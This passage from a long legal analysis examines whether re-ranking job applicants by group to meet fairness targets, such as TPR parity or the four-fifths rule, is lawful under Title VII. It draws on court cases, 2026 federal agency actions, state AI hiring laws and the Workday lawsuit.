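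Each step is weaker for a finished ranking than for a model under construction. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Gorsuch described the usual test of causation as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. In the ten-candidate example, if A.84 had belonged to group B, DetGreedy would have ranked him fifth. Kim considers this the wrong test for software and would instead ask what would have happened if the designers had ignored race. Her test gives the same answer here, because A.84 was fifth before the employer ran DetGreedy.

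The missing baseline makes it hard to challenge a model's design, but an employer that post-processes a ranking has the original order on file. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the employer could name the 25 people it removed to reach TPR parity, all from group A. Kim defends some models that use race as an input partly because their effects vary within each group, so some white applicants gain while others lose. Moving one group up a finished list has no such mixed effect. Bent points out that courts may care how visible an adjustment is and whether anyone can identify the people who lost by it.

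The employer might answer that it adopted DetGreedy before anybody applied, so the algorithm is part of the design. Kim reads *Ricci* as protecting candidates who had prepared for a test that the city promised to use, and people who send in a resume have no comparable expectations. The Court did allow employers to consider race when they design a test to give everyone a fair opportunity. But it described that as an opportunity for all individuals "regardless of their race", and DetGreedy checks each applicant's group before it fills a place.

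The argument also requires that the scores be biased. If the same score means different things in the two groups, the employer can say that it is correcting an error, but then it should adjust the scores by the measured bias and accept whatever selection rates or TPRs result. An employer with a parity target instead chooses the result first and changes the ranking until it reaches that result.

Kim accepts much of this. She thinks an employer likely breaks the law if it selects a fixed percentage of the top scorers from each group, or transforms scores by race to make the outcomes proportional. She expects courts to treat such methods as quotas even if the software is not an "employment related test". She is more confident that employers can lawfully make choices during design, such as changing the label or collecting more data on one group. In her view, models that use race to let other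 features count differently for different groups fall between the two. Her example is a model that predicts reoffending, in which unstable housing might matter less for minority defendants than for white ones.

Her reasoning slightly favours TPR parity over a selection ratio. She expects a model to be more legally vulnerable the more it appears designed to produce proportional outcomes regardless of other considerations, and more defensible if its designers can give substantive reasons for their choices. Wanting qualified people to have equal chances is such a reason. But an employer that lowers one group's cut-off until the two groups' TPRs match is still using race mechanically to reach a numerical target, and if the scores are calibrated, it isn't correcting an error. Her argument better supports treating a TPR gap as a reason to recheck the labels.

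Kim wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. She had cited earlier admissions rulings to show that a racial classification can survive strict scrutiny, and *SFFA* removed most of that support. *SFFA* did not interpret Title VII, but Chief Justice Roberts called college admissions zero-sum, so a benefit to some applicants comes at the expense of others, and the same is true of a shortlist with 50 places.

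*SFFA* leaves open Kim's main distinction, between thinking about race when designing a process and sorting individuals by race. A pending case that may test it is described in Bloomberg Government's *White Philadelphia Police Officers Sue City Over DEI Policies* (2026), which reports that five officers are challenging the city's "Rule of Five" promotion policy, which aims to raise the number of women and minority officers in supervisory jobs. If the rule treats every candidate alike, the court will have to decide how much its purpose matters.

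### Voluntary affirmative action

Bent considers voluntary affirmative action the most promising defence if re-ranking is discrimination. The defence comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Kaiser Aluminum and its union had set up a training programme for skilled craft jobs, from which employers had long excluded Black workers. Places went by seniority, except that at least half were reserved for Black workers. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued and lost.

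*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) involved something closer to a ranking. A county agency in California promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson. Interviewers had scored Johnson at 75 and Joyce at 73, and the agency rated both well qualified. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. Its affirmative action plan did not reserve any jobs but let managers consider sex as one factor, and the Court upheld the promotion.

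The two rulings set conditions that a standing re-ranking rule would have to meet:

| Condition | Kaiser's plan | A standing re-ranking rule |
|---|---|---|
| It corrects a marked imbalance in a job with a history of segregation | 1.83% of skilled craft workers were Black, against 39% of the local labour force | It corrects a gap in the shortlist, whatever the workforce looks like |
| It does not unnecessarily harm other workers | Nobody lost a job, and white workers could still get half the places | Nobody loses a job, and group A still gets many of the interviews |
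| It is temporary | It would end when the share of Black craft workers roughly matched the labour force | It applies to every vacancy, with no end date |

A re-ranking rule could probably meet the second condition. Kaiser's plan was itself numerical, so using numbers does not by itself defeat the defence, although in *Johnson* the Court also accepted a manager weighing sex as one factor in choosing between two close candidates.

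The first condition is a bigger problem because neither parity measure takes the employer's existing workforce into account. An insurance company whose claims staff is already half group B could have a shortlist with a disparate impact ratio of 0.67, while one with no group B staff could pass both tests on this year's applicants. For jobs that need special training, the Court in *Johnson* compared the employer's staff with the qualified people in the labour force. That comparison is closer to TPR parity because it counts only qualified people, but it measures who holds the jobs, not who gets an interview.

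An employer would also struggle to claim that it was undoing an old pattern of segregation if its software moved women up for one vacancy and men up for the next. This could happen because DetGreedy raises whichever group falls behind, and studies have reached different conclusions about which race or sex language models favour.

The third condition would require the employer to calculate when to end the rule. Suppose a company has 200 claims handlers, 20 of them from group B, and group B makes up 30% of qualified people in the area. A workforce in the same proportion would include 60 people from group B. Each year 40 handlers leave, in proportion to their groups' numbers, and the company hires 40 replacements under a rule that half must come from group B. Group B's number rises to 36 after one year, about 49 after two and 59 after three, when the company should end the rule. Otherwise the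 number would keep rising towards 100, and the company would be permanently setting the racial balance of its workforce, which the plan in *Weber* did not do.

An employer that relies on these cases today also has to consider how the Supreme Court now reads Title VII. *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) concerned a heterosexual woman who said that her employer had favoured gay colleagues. Several appeals courts had required plaintiffs from majority groups to produce extra evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Court unanimously rejected this requirement because the statute protects every individual in the same terms. A.84 would therefore face the same standard as anyone else. *Ames* was about evidence and did not overrule *Weber*, but a Court that reads the text this way might not decide *Weber* as it did in 1979.

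Lower courts already apply *Ames* strictly. In the Third Circuit's *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* (2026), a white deputy police chief had lost a promotion to an Arab Muslim captain. The borough conceded that it had considered the captain's race and religion, and one council member testified that he preferred the captain partly because "he's a minority". Judge Bove wrote that the "naked invocation of a diversity preference" is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision. The court sent the case back for trial even though the council had also considered other factors.

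The Third Circuit decided *Massey* under the Constitution and New Jersey's discrimination law, not Title VII, though it predicted that the state law would follow *Ames*. The ruling still shows what an employer would need on file. Drawing on New Jersey case law, the court required a valid plan to contain a finding of racial imbalance and the basis for it, a goal for correcting the imbalance, and standards for reaching the goal. The borough's recruitment policy had none of these. A configuration file with a target share for each group would supply a goal and a method, but no finding of imbalance.

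### The EEOC's withdrawn guidelines

From 1979 the EEOC also gave employers guidelines for affirmative action plans. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that a plan could be acceptable if the employer's analysis found an actual or potential adverse impact on a group. An employer could therefore base a plan on a low disparate impact ratio, which made the guidelines more permissive than *Weber* and *Johnson*. Employers that followed the guidelines in good faith could also use that as a defence if sued.

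The Commission voted to rescind the guidelines on June 29, 2026, saying that they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court rulings (EEOC, 2026). Employers cannot use the good-faith defence for decisions made after the rescission, but may still be able to use it for earlier ones. The defence had little practical value. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, the Commission could find no court decision in which the guidelines had protected an employer.

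The rescission does not change Title VII or overrule *Weber* and *Johnson*, and the Commission took no position on whether those cases remain good law. Both decisions bind lower courts until the Supreme Court overrules them. A group of former officials, including five former commissioners, made the same point, and FindLaw (2026) quotes their warning that the rescission will "only expose employers to more legal risk" if they adopt new plans. The warning is reasonable because Venable expects the agency to look harder at programmes that consider race or sex. But *Weber*'s conditions were already the greater obstacle to a standing re-ranking rule.

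### Borrowing from government contracting

Government employers must satisfy the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause as well as Title VII. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, whose work Kim discusses, concluded that many fairness adjustments would probably fail this test. They looked for a legal basis for such adjustments in cases on government contracts, where courts have let public bodies use race to remedy their own past discrimination. They urged computer scientists to measure how much of a present gap comes from specific past discrimination, and to size the adjustment to match.

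The method would limit the adjustment to the part of the gap that the employer's own past discrimination is proven to have caused, a limit that neither parity measure has. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the unadjusted list selected 24% of group A and 6% of group B, a gap of 18 points. Suppose a city employer proved that its own past discrimination caused a third of that gap. It could then close 6 points by selecting 105 people from group A and 45 from group B. The disparate impact ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.43, still far below four-fifths. The list would also fall short of TPR parity, which selected 55 people from group B.

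Kim's objection is mostly practical. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a gap between races does not by itself prove that a government discriminated. There must also be evidence that it intended to. That evidence becomes harder to find over time, and a city that collected it would be helping others sue it. She also thinks the proposal addresses the wrong problem, because software can disadvantage a group through careless choices of data or labels even if the employer has never intended to discriminate.

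Later rulings leave room for only a narrow version of the proposal. In *SFFA* the Supreme Court still recognised a compelling interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. In *Massey* the Third Circuit likewise required proof that an imbalance came from earlier intentional discrimination, and the borough had offered none. The court also rejected the borough's reliance on settlements with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, because the borough had not shown that they were related to the promotion.

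### Avoiding disparate impact liability

In the third argument, the employer concedes that re-ranking by group is disparate treatment but relies on the exception in *Ricci*. It claims that its unadjusted ranking would have exposed it to a disparate impact claim, and that it re-ranked to prevent one.

A ratio below 0.8 is not enough on its own to provide the strong basis in evidence. In *Ricci*, 64% of white candidates passed the captain's exam, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59 for each group. On the lieutenant's exam, the pass rates were 58.1% for white, 31.6% for Black and 20% for Hispanic candidates, which gives ratios of 0.54 and 0.34. The Court agreed that gaps this large were enough to begin a disparate impact case, but they were still far from a strong basis for thinking that the city would lose one. The city would have been liable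 only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused to adopt an equally valid alternative with less impact, and it had no strong evidence of either.

The company with the claims-handler shortlist would be in a worse position than New Haven. Its ratio of 0.67 was higher than any of the city's, and the gap was not statistically significant. A gap in TPR would help the company a little more, because it suggests that the software overlooks qualified people from one group. But accurate scores can also produce such a gap, so the gap doesn't show that the ranking is unrelated to the job. The ratio is also losing official support. The Justice Department attacked the disparate impact guidelines in June 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

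Better evidence exists, but it makes re-ranking harder to justify. If an employer has a study showing that its scores do not predict performance, it has little reason to keep using them, yet DetGreedy and separate cut-offs keep the score order within each group. If it has found another model that predicts equally well with a smaller gap, it can avoid liability by adopting that model, without moving anyone by race. Re-ranking is the natural remedy only if the scores are sound within each group but misleading for comparisons between groups, which an employer can show only with performance data for both groups.

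Even strong evidence may not justify rescoring a test by race. In his opinion for the Court in *Ricci*, Justice Kennedy observed that the score-alteration ban already stops employers from doing this. He treated throwing out the whole test as a greater step and allowed it only with strong evidence. The Court did not decide whether the same evidence would excuse rescoring.

In *Don't Let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022), Jad Salem, Deven Desai and Swati Gupta propose getting around the problem by accounting for uncertainty in scores, so that the employer ranks one candidate above another only when the evidence can separate them. They compare this with banding. Suppose each score in the ten-candidate example could be wrong by up to 0.04 in either direction. A.84's true score could then be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.88, and B.79's anywhere from 0.75 to 0.83. These ranges overlap, so the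 employer cannot say which of the two is better, but it can say that A.95 is better than B.79.

As with the score band, A.84, A.80 and B.79 are then effectively tied for the fifth place. A random draw would give each a one-in-three chance. The expected selection rates would be 61% for group A and 33% for group B, a ratio of 0.55, compared with 0.38 on the original list. The employer would narrow the gap without using anyone's group, but it would not meet the four-fifths rule.

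To do better, the employer would have to choose B.79 because of her group, which would raise the same objection as San Francisco's first police promotion plan. Giving group B wider ranges, on the ground that its scores are less reliable, would also make the ranking depend on group.

An employer that has measured the error in its scores can show that the five-point difference between A.84 and B.79 is weak evidence of who would do the job better. Unlike the disparate impact ratio, this is evidence about the quality of the ranking, which is what *Ricci* requires. It supports treating the two candidates as tied, but it gives the employer no reason to prefer either.

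## What disparate impact law asks of a hiring ranking

Under *Ricci*, an employer that re-ranks by group to avoid a disparate impact claim needs strong evidence that it would have lost one. Section 703(k) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, sets out how such a claim proceeds:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
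2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

Lawyers call this burden-shifting because the duty to prove passes from one side to the other. The disparate impact ratio is used at step one. TPR parity depends on evidence about who was qualified, which matters mostly at steps two and three.

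### Step one: which practice, and whose selection rates

At step one, an applicant from group B compares selection rates and usually adds a test of statistical significance. She does not have to prove that the software overlooked qualified people. A court may leave out of the comparison people who lack a basic requirement, such as a licence that every claims handler must hold, but this filter is much looser than a performance rating.

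Equal TPRs are therefore not a defense at this step. The claims-handler shortlist had a TPR of 60% in both groups and a disparate impact ratio of 0.67. If ten times as many people had applied and the rates had stayed the same, the gap in selection rates would be highly statistically significant, and the company would have to justify its ranking even though it had met TPR parity exactly.

The applicant must also name the practice that caused the gap. A hiring process may include a program that reads resumes, a model that scores them, a cut-off and a recruiter who picks from the list. If the model ranks the groups alike and the recruiter skips names from group B, the model is not the cause. When the elements of a process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the statute lets the applicant challenge the process as a whole. A model that blends hundreds of features into one score would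 probably count as a single practice. The cut-off and the re-ranking step are easier to separate, because the software can log the list before and after each one.

### Why a balanced final list may not help

Connecticut once required state employees who wanted to become welfare eligibility supervisors to pass a written exam. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered these results:

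| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted in the end | 11 (23%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The state used an affirmative action programme to choose the supervisors from those who had passed. Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. The state answered that Black candidates had been promoted at a higher rate than white ones overall, so nobody could claim a disparate impact. The Court rejected this "bottom line" defence by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects the individual's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black employees did not make up for excluding these four.

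Justice Powell objected in dissent that disparate impact is a theory about groups, so a court should look at how the group fared in the whole process. His objection has some merit, because an applicant may use group statistics to bring the claim but the employer may not use them to answer it. However, the majority's rule fits the wording Congress adopted nine years later, which refers to a "particular employment practice".

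*Teal* matters for post-processing because employers often re-rank after a cut-off has already rejected some applicants. Suppose 500 people from each group apply, and the software's cut-off keeps 250 from group A and 150 from group B, a ratio of 0.6. The employer then runs DetGreedy on the remaining 400 people and interviews 75 from each group, so the overall ratio is 1. The 350 people from group B whom the cut-off rejected can still challenge it, and the group A applicants who lost interviews to the re-ranking can now also sue for disparate treatment.

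The employer would have a stronger defense against the disparate impact claim if it re-ranked all 1,000 applicants and rejected nobody earlier, because there would then be no screening step with unequal pass rates to challenge. It would still face the disparate treatment claim.

The Uniform Guidelines adopted a version of the bottom-line idea in 1978. If the total process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not ask the employer to examine each component. This was a promise about how the agencies would use their discretion, and after *Teal* it does not protect an employer from an applicant's lawsuit.

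### Step two: is the ranking job related?

At step two, the employer must show that the ranking measures something that matters for the job. The Guidelines recognise three ways to show this. Criterion-related validity means that scores correlate with job performance in the employer's data. Content validity means that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means that the test measures a trait, such as reasoning ability, that research has shown to matter for the job.

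A model trained on performance ratings best fits criterion-related validity, the first type of evidence in the Uniform Guidelines. Showing this validity requires the same labels as calculating a TPR. Employers usually report a correlation between scores and performance, but they can also use a table of past employees that shows how many good performers the ranking would have found. Low TPRs in both groups would suggest a weak test, whether or not they are equal. A model trained on recruiters' callbacks is harder to defend under the Guidelines because callbacks do not measure performance.

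Under the Guidelines, evidence that supports a cut-off score may not be enough to support selection in rank order, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. For example, an employer's data may show that people who score above 0.6 do the job better than people who score below it, but show no difference in performance between people who score 0.80 and 0.86. The employer could then defend a cut-off of 0.6 but might have trouble defending a list that puts 0.86 ahead of 0.80.

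Section 14B(8) (29 CFR 1607.14(B)(8)) deals with differences between groups. When a procedure has an adverse impact, it asks larger employers and test developers to study "fairness" where they have enough data. In this section, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower and the difference in scores does not show up as a difference in performance. Suppose an employer hires people from both groups across a range of scores and records a year later how many are doing well:

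| Score when hired | Group A | Group B, if the scores are fair | Group B, if the scores are unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 0.80 and above | 75% | 75% | 90% |

In the third column, a score means the same thing in both groups. Group B may still have a lower TPR, but a fairness study would find no unfairness. In the last column, people from group B do better than their scores predict, which is Anne Cleary's idea of test bias. The definition does not include Nancy Cole's idea, which became TPR parity. A gap in TPR is a good reason to run a fairness study, but an employer whose study gave the result in the third column could use it in its defence.

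The Guidelines also allow an employer with an unfair test to revise or replace it, or to keep it and change how it is used so that a person's chance of selection matches their chance of doing the job well. In 1978, keeping the test could mean setting a lower cut-off for the underrated group. Since 1991 the score-alteration ban has ruled that out for employment tests, and a regulation cannot override a statute. In practice, an employer that finds its test unfair has to fix it or stop using it.

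### Step three: a better alternative

A ranking that predicts performance can still be unlawful if another practice would serve the employer with less impact. At this step both kinds of measurement are useful together. Take the employer with 1,000 applicants and 150 places, and suppose an expert for the rejected applicants builds a second model that ignores group and uses the same data:

| | Employer's model | Alternative model |
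|---|---|---|
| Selected, A and B | 120 and 30 | 105 and 45 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Qualified people selected | 114 | 113 |

The alternative has less impact, as measured by the ratio, but it selects 113 qualified people instead of 114. Its ratio is still far below 0.8, which doesn't matter because the statute requires only a reduction in impact. These cases are decided on questions like whether 113 is as good as 114.

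The applicants probably could not propose DetGreedy as the alternative, because the employer would likely violate Title VII by adopting it. The alternative has to be something the employer may lawfully do, such as using a different model, a different label or a structured interview.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The federal government now rejects much of this account. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered a question from the chair of the EEOC. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's reading of the law, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional.

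The constitutional argument against disparate impact liability is that it pushes employers to discriminate, which the Constitution forbids the government to do. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that can lose a lawsuit over statistical disparities will adjust its decisions by race to avoid them. The main example is New Haven, which discarded its exam results. An employer that re-ranks applicants until the disparate impact ratio reaches 0.8 would be an even clearer example.

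The opinion does not conclude that section 703(k) is void. It reads the section narrowly, as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and sets three limits:

- Business necessity is a low bar. The practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and the law presumes that requirements such as aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job related.
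- The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the gap, and must allege facts that make this plausible from the start of the case.
- The applicant must prove that an available alternative would have less impact and work equally well, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

On this reading, the employer in the last example would almost certainly win. Sorting resumes by relevant experience is rational, and the difference between 113 and 114 is debatable. A model trained on callbacks would probably pass too. The opinion also warns that checking for adverse impact, which the Guidelines expect, brings race into employment decisions. It says that an employer cannot defend a practice as necessary for a diverse workforce.

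The second limit is the least controversial, since the Supreme Court required proof of specific causation in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) and Congress kept the requirement in 1991. The first limit is much harder to square with the statute, because "convenient" is arguably an easier standard for employers to meet than the one Congress was reacting against. *Wards Cove* left the burden of persuasion on the worker throughout and required only that a practice serve the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way. In the 1991 Act, Congress reversed the ruling on the burden and stated that it was codifying business necessity as *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove* had described it.

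The third limit has a similar problem. When the opinion summarises the statute, it inserts "equally effective" in brackets before "alternative employment practice", though the statute does not contain those words. The opinion cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that cost counts. But under section 703(k), the law on alternatives is the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The opinion does have an older authority, a passage in *Watson* (1988) that makes the same point, but only four justices joined that passage.

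The rest of the opinion's argument relies on recent rulings under other statutes. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case, the Supreme Court read a ban on discriminatory results as applying only when the circumstances strongly suggest intent. The Office of Legal Counsel expects the Court to treat Title VII the same way. It may be right, since Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional, and the Court has moved towards his view since then. But in *Griggs*, which has not been overruled, the Court upheld a claim even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The National Women's Law Center (NWLC, 2026) replies that the opinion ignores more than fifty years of settled law and Congress's intent in 1991.

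Courts do not have to follow the DOJ opinion. It does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable, according to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm also expects employers to use the opinion's arguments. Private plaintiffs may still sue, according to Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). A worker has to file a charge with the EEOC first, but can go to court once the agency closes it.

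So far, the practical change is in who brings disparate impact cases. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory. Employers must now decide whether to keep testing their tools for disparate impact. An employer that stops will not know whether it has a problem at step one. An employer that continues creates records that a rejected group A applicant might use if the employer then uses them to make decisions by race. The safer course is to test and to respond by examining the labels and the model.

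### What happens to the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Guidelines themselves. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two actions. The first would rescind the interpretive part, which includes the four-fifths rule and the validation standards. The agency listed it as a final rule without inviting public comment, and planned to finish it in November 2026 with effect from January 2027. It went to the White House for review in October 2026, and no report of a final rule had appeared by early December. The second action would end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity, and must go through public comment first.

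The rescission would apply only to the EEOC and, according to the agency's summary, would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines, which the Departments of Justice and Labor also adopted in 1978. It also would not change section 703(k), so applicants could still bring claims and employers would still have to show business necessity.

Step one would change least, since most federal courts already rely on statistical significance. Step two would change more, because employers would lose an official method for proving validity. The Office of Legal Counsel calls the method's documentation requirements overbearing, counting 34 essential items for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. But an employer that followed the method knew roughly what a court would accept. National Law Review says courts may continue to find the validation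 principles persuasive, because they rest on decades of research and Supreme Court precedent, and advises employers to keep their validation records.

### The Montgomery County case

On October 19, 2026 the Supreme Court took up a school admissions case that could affect how courts judge changes that don't use group membership but aim at group balance. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), Montgomery County, Maryland, enters students in a lottery for selective programmes at four middle schools if they score well enough on standardised tests. Students at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores. A group of parents says the county designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American students.

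The trial court dismissed the case, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed on February 3, 2026 (Supreme Court docket, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, 2026), because Asian American students were still winning a larger share of places than their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targeted it must show that it suffered disproportionate harm.

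The Fourth Circuit's benchmark is close to a comparison of selection rates. For the employer with 1,000 applicants, moving from the unadjusted list to the TPR-parity list lowers group A's selection rate from 24% to 19% and raises group B's from 6% to 11%. Suppose the employer were a city that reached the second list with a new scoring formula that ignored group. Group A would have suffered no harm when judged against the applicant pool, because its selection rate would still be the higher one, but it would have lost 25 interviews compared with the old formula. The parents argue that the pool benchmark lets a government "set specific racial targets, hit them", and avoid any inquiry into its purpose. The county answers that its lottery is colourblind.

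Like the parents, the Office of Legal Counsel considers a race-neutral change to be intentional discrimination if it was made to alter racial balance. A ruling for the parents would let their lawsuit continue and would directly affect public employers, which the Equal Protection Clause binds. It would affect private employers indirectly, by influencing how courts think about purpose under Title VII. Argument is due in the coming months.

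### State and city rules

As federal agencies withdraw, states and cities are setting more of the rules. Several of them regulate hiring software directly, but most don't specify how to measure a gap between groups.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual audit that reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. If a tool selects or rejects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares "scoring rates", the share of each category that scores above the median.

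The median is an odd cutoff for measuring a shortlist, because the ratio there can differ from the ratio in the shortlist. The top 100 of the 200 claims-handler applicants include 55 people from group A and 45 from group B, so the employer could truthfully publish a ratio of 0.82. In the shortlist of 50 that a recruiter sees, the ratio is 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that reports 0.5 complies if it publishes the audit and notifies applicants.

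New York City's enforcement has been weak. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day. But a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified only one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated decision systems took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to hiring software, require employers to keep the data for four years, and make testing for bias relevant to a claim or a defence. A court may consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that found a gap and did nothing would be in a weak legal position, but the state constitution bars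 public employers from responding with a preference by race or sex. The rules do not name a measure, but California's general regulation on employee selection has long adopted the Uniform Guidelines, so the four-fifths rule may still apply there after the EEOC drops it.

Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use zip codes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also tell people that they use AI. The act doesn't specify how large a discriminatory effect must be to violate it, or how to calculate that effect.

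Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026. According to Mills, it bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

Colorado's law has been the least settled. The legislature passed a broad act on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026 to allow time for changes, so an employer there needs to check which text applies when it ranks applicants. The 2024 text required employers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful differences in impact, but did not specify a measure of impact. Its definition of the term excluded using a system solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order criticised Colorado's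 by name.

| Rule | Measure it names | Minimum | Adjustment by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Ratio of selection rates | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | Allowed in 1978 for unfair tests; barred for tests since 1991 |
| New York City | Ratio of selection or scoring rates | None | Not addressed |
| California | None in the AI rules; the Guidelines by reference | None in the AI rules | Not required |
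| Illinois | None | None | Not addressed |
| Colorado, 2024 text | None | None | Not required; widening the pool was exempt |

None of these rules mentions true positive rates, and none requires an employer to adjust a ranking by group. Colorado's exemption came closest to permitting this, but it concerned who enters the pool. A state could not have gone much further, because Title VII overrides state discrimination laws that require or permit something it forbids. A state law that allowed separate cut-offs by race on an employment test would therefore give employers no protection.

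### Mobley v. Workday

The lawsuit against Workday is the most prominent test of how disparate impact law applies to ranking software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, because Workday is headquartered there.

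On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to dissolve the group suing over age and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the case concerns three features. One compares a resume with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built these features with different data, and each of its more than 11,500 customers decides whether to switch them on and how to set them. Workday also says there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined that group.

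Much of this dispute is about step one. If each employer's configuration is a separate practice, the applicants need selection rates for each employer, and many of those pools will be too small to show a statistically significant gap. If the shared software is the practice, they can combine the pools, and even a modest gap across millions of applications would be significant. But a combined figure can mix employers where the tool ranked older applicants lower with others where it made no difference. If Lin dissolves the group bringing the age claims, its members would have to sue individually, and each would still need data on the rest of the pool to calculate a selection rate.

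The age claim rests on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which the Office of Legal Counsel left out of its opinion because courts do not give age the same constitutional protection as race. The race and sex claims are more vulnerable to the opinion's arguments. Lin will hear the request to dissolve the group bringing the age claim on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software had a disparate impact on anyone.

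## Reaching either criterion without using group membership in the decision

The lawful alternatives at step three of a disparate impact claim are mostly group-blind methods, which score everyone by the same formula without using anyone's group membership. The employer may use group data beforehand to build the formula or to choose among several. These methods can narrow a gap in selection rates or TPRs, but they rarely hit a target exactly.

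### Changing the inputs, the data or the label

The simplest method is to drop an input. For example, if a score for high school activities widens the gap between groups and barely helps to predict performance, the developer can rebuild the model without it. Dropping an input that does predict performance makes the model less accurate.

A developer can also change how much each past case counts in training. In *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues gave the model extra examples of minority members who had performed well. Adverse impact fell slightly, and so did accuracy.

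Changing the label can do more. Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of real medical software that, like the hospital example given earlier, predicted spending instead of illness, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white one to get the same score. When the researchers predicted chronic conditions instead, the model was about as accurate and the disparity was much smaller. Similarly, an employer with biased supervisor ratings could instead predict the share of a claims handler's decisions that survive a later review.

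### Weighting two tests differently

Suppose the insurance company gives 100 applicants from each group a reasoning test and an exercise with sample claims files. Everybody scores either 90 or 60 on each. Within each row of this table, the same share of people is qualified in both groups:

| Who scored 90 | Group A | Group B | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both tests | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| On the reasoning test only | 18 | 12 | 50% |
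| On the files exercise only | 12 | 18 | 50% |
| On neither | 50 | 60 | 10% |

The company interviews everyone with a weighted score of at least 75. If the reasoning test counts for 70%, a candidate with 90 on reasoning and 60 on the files gets 81 and passes, while a candidate with 60 on reasoning and 90 on the files gets 69 and fails. If the company swaps the weights, the first candidate fails and the second passes.

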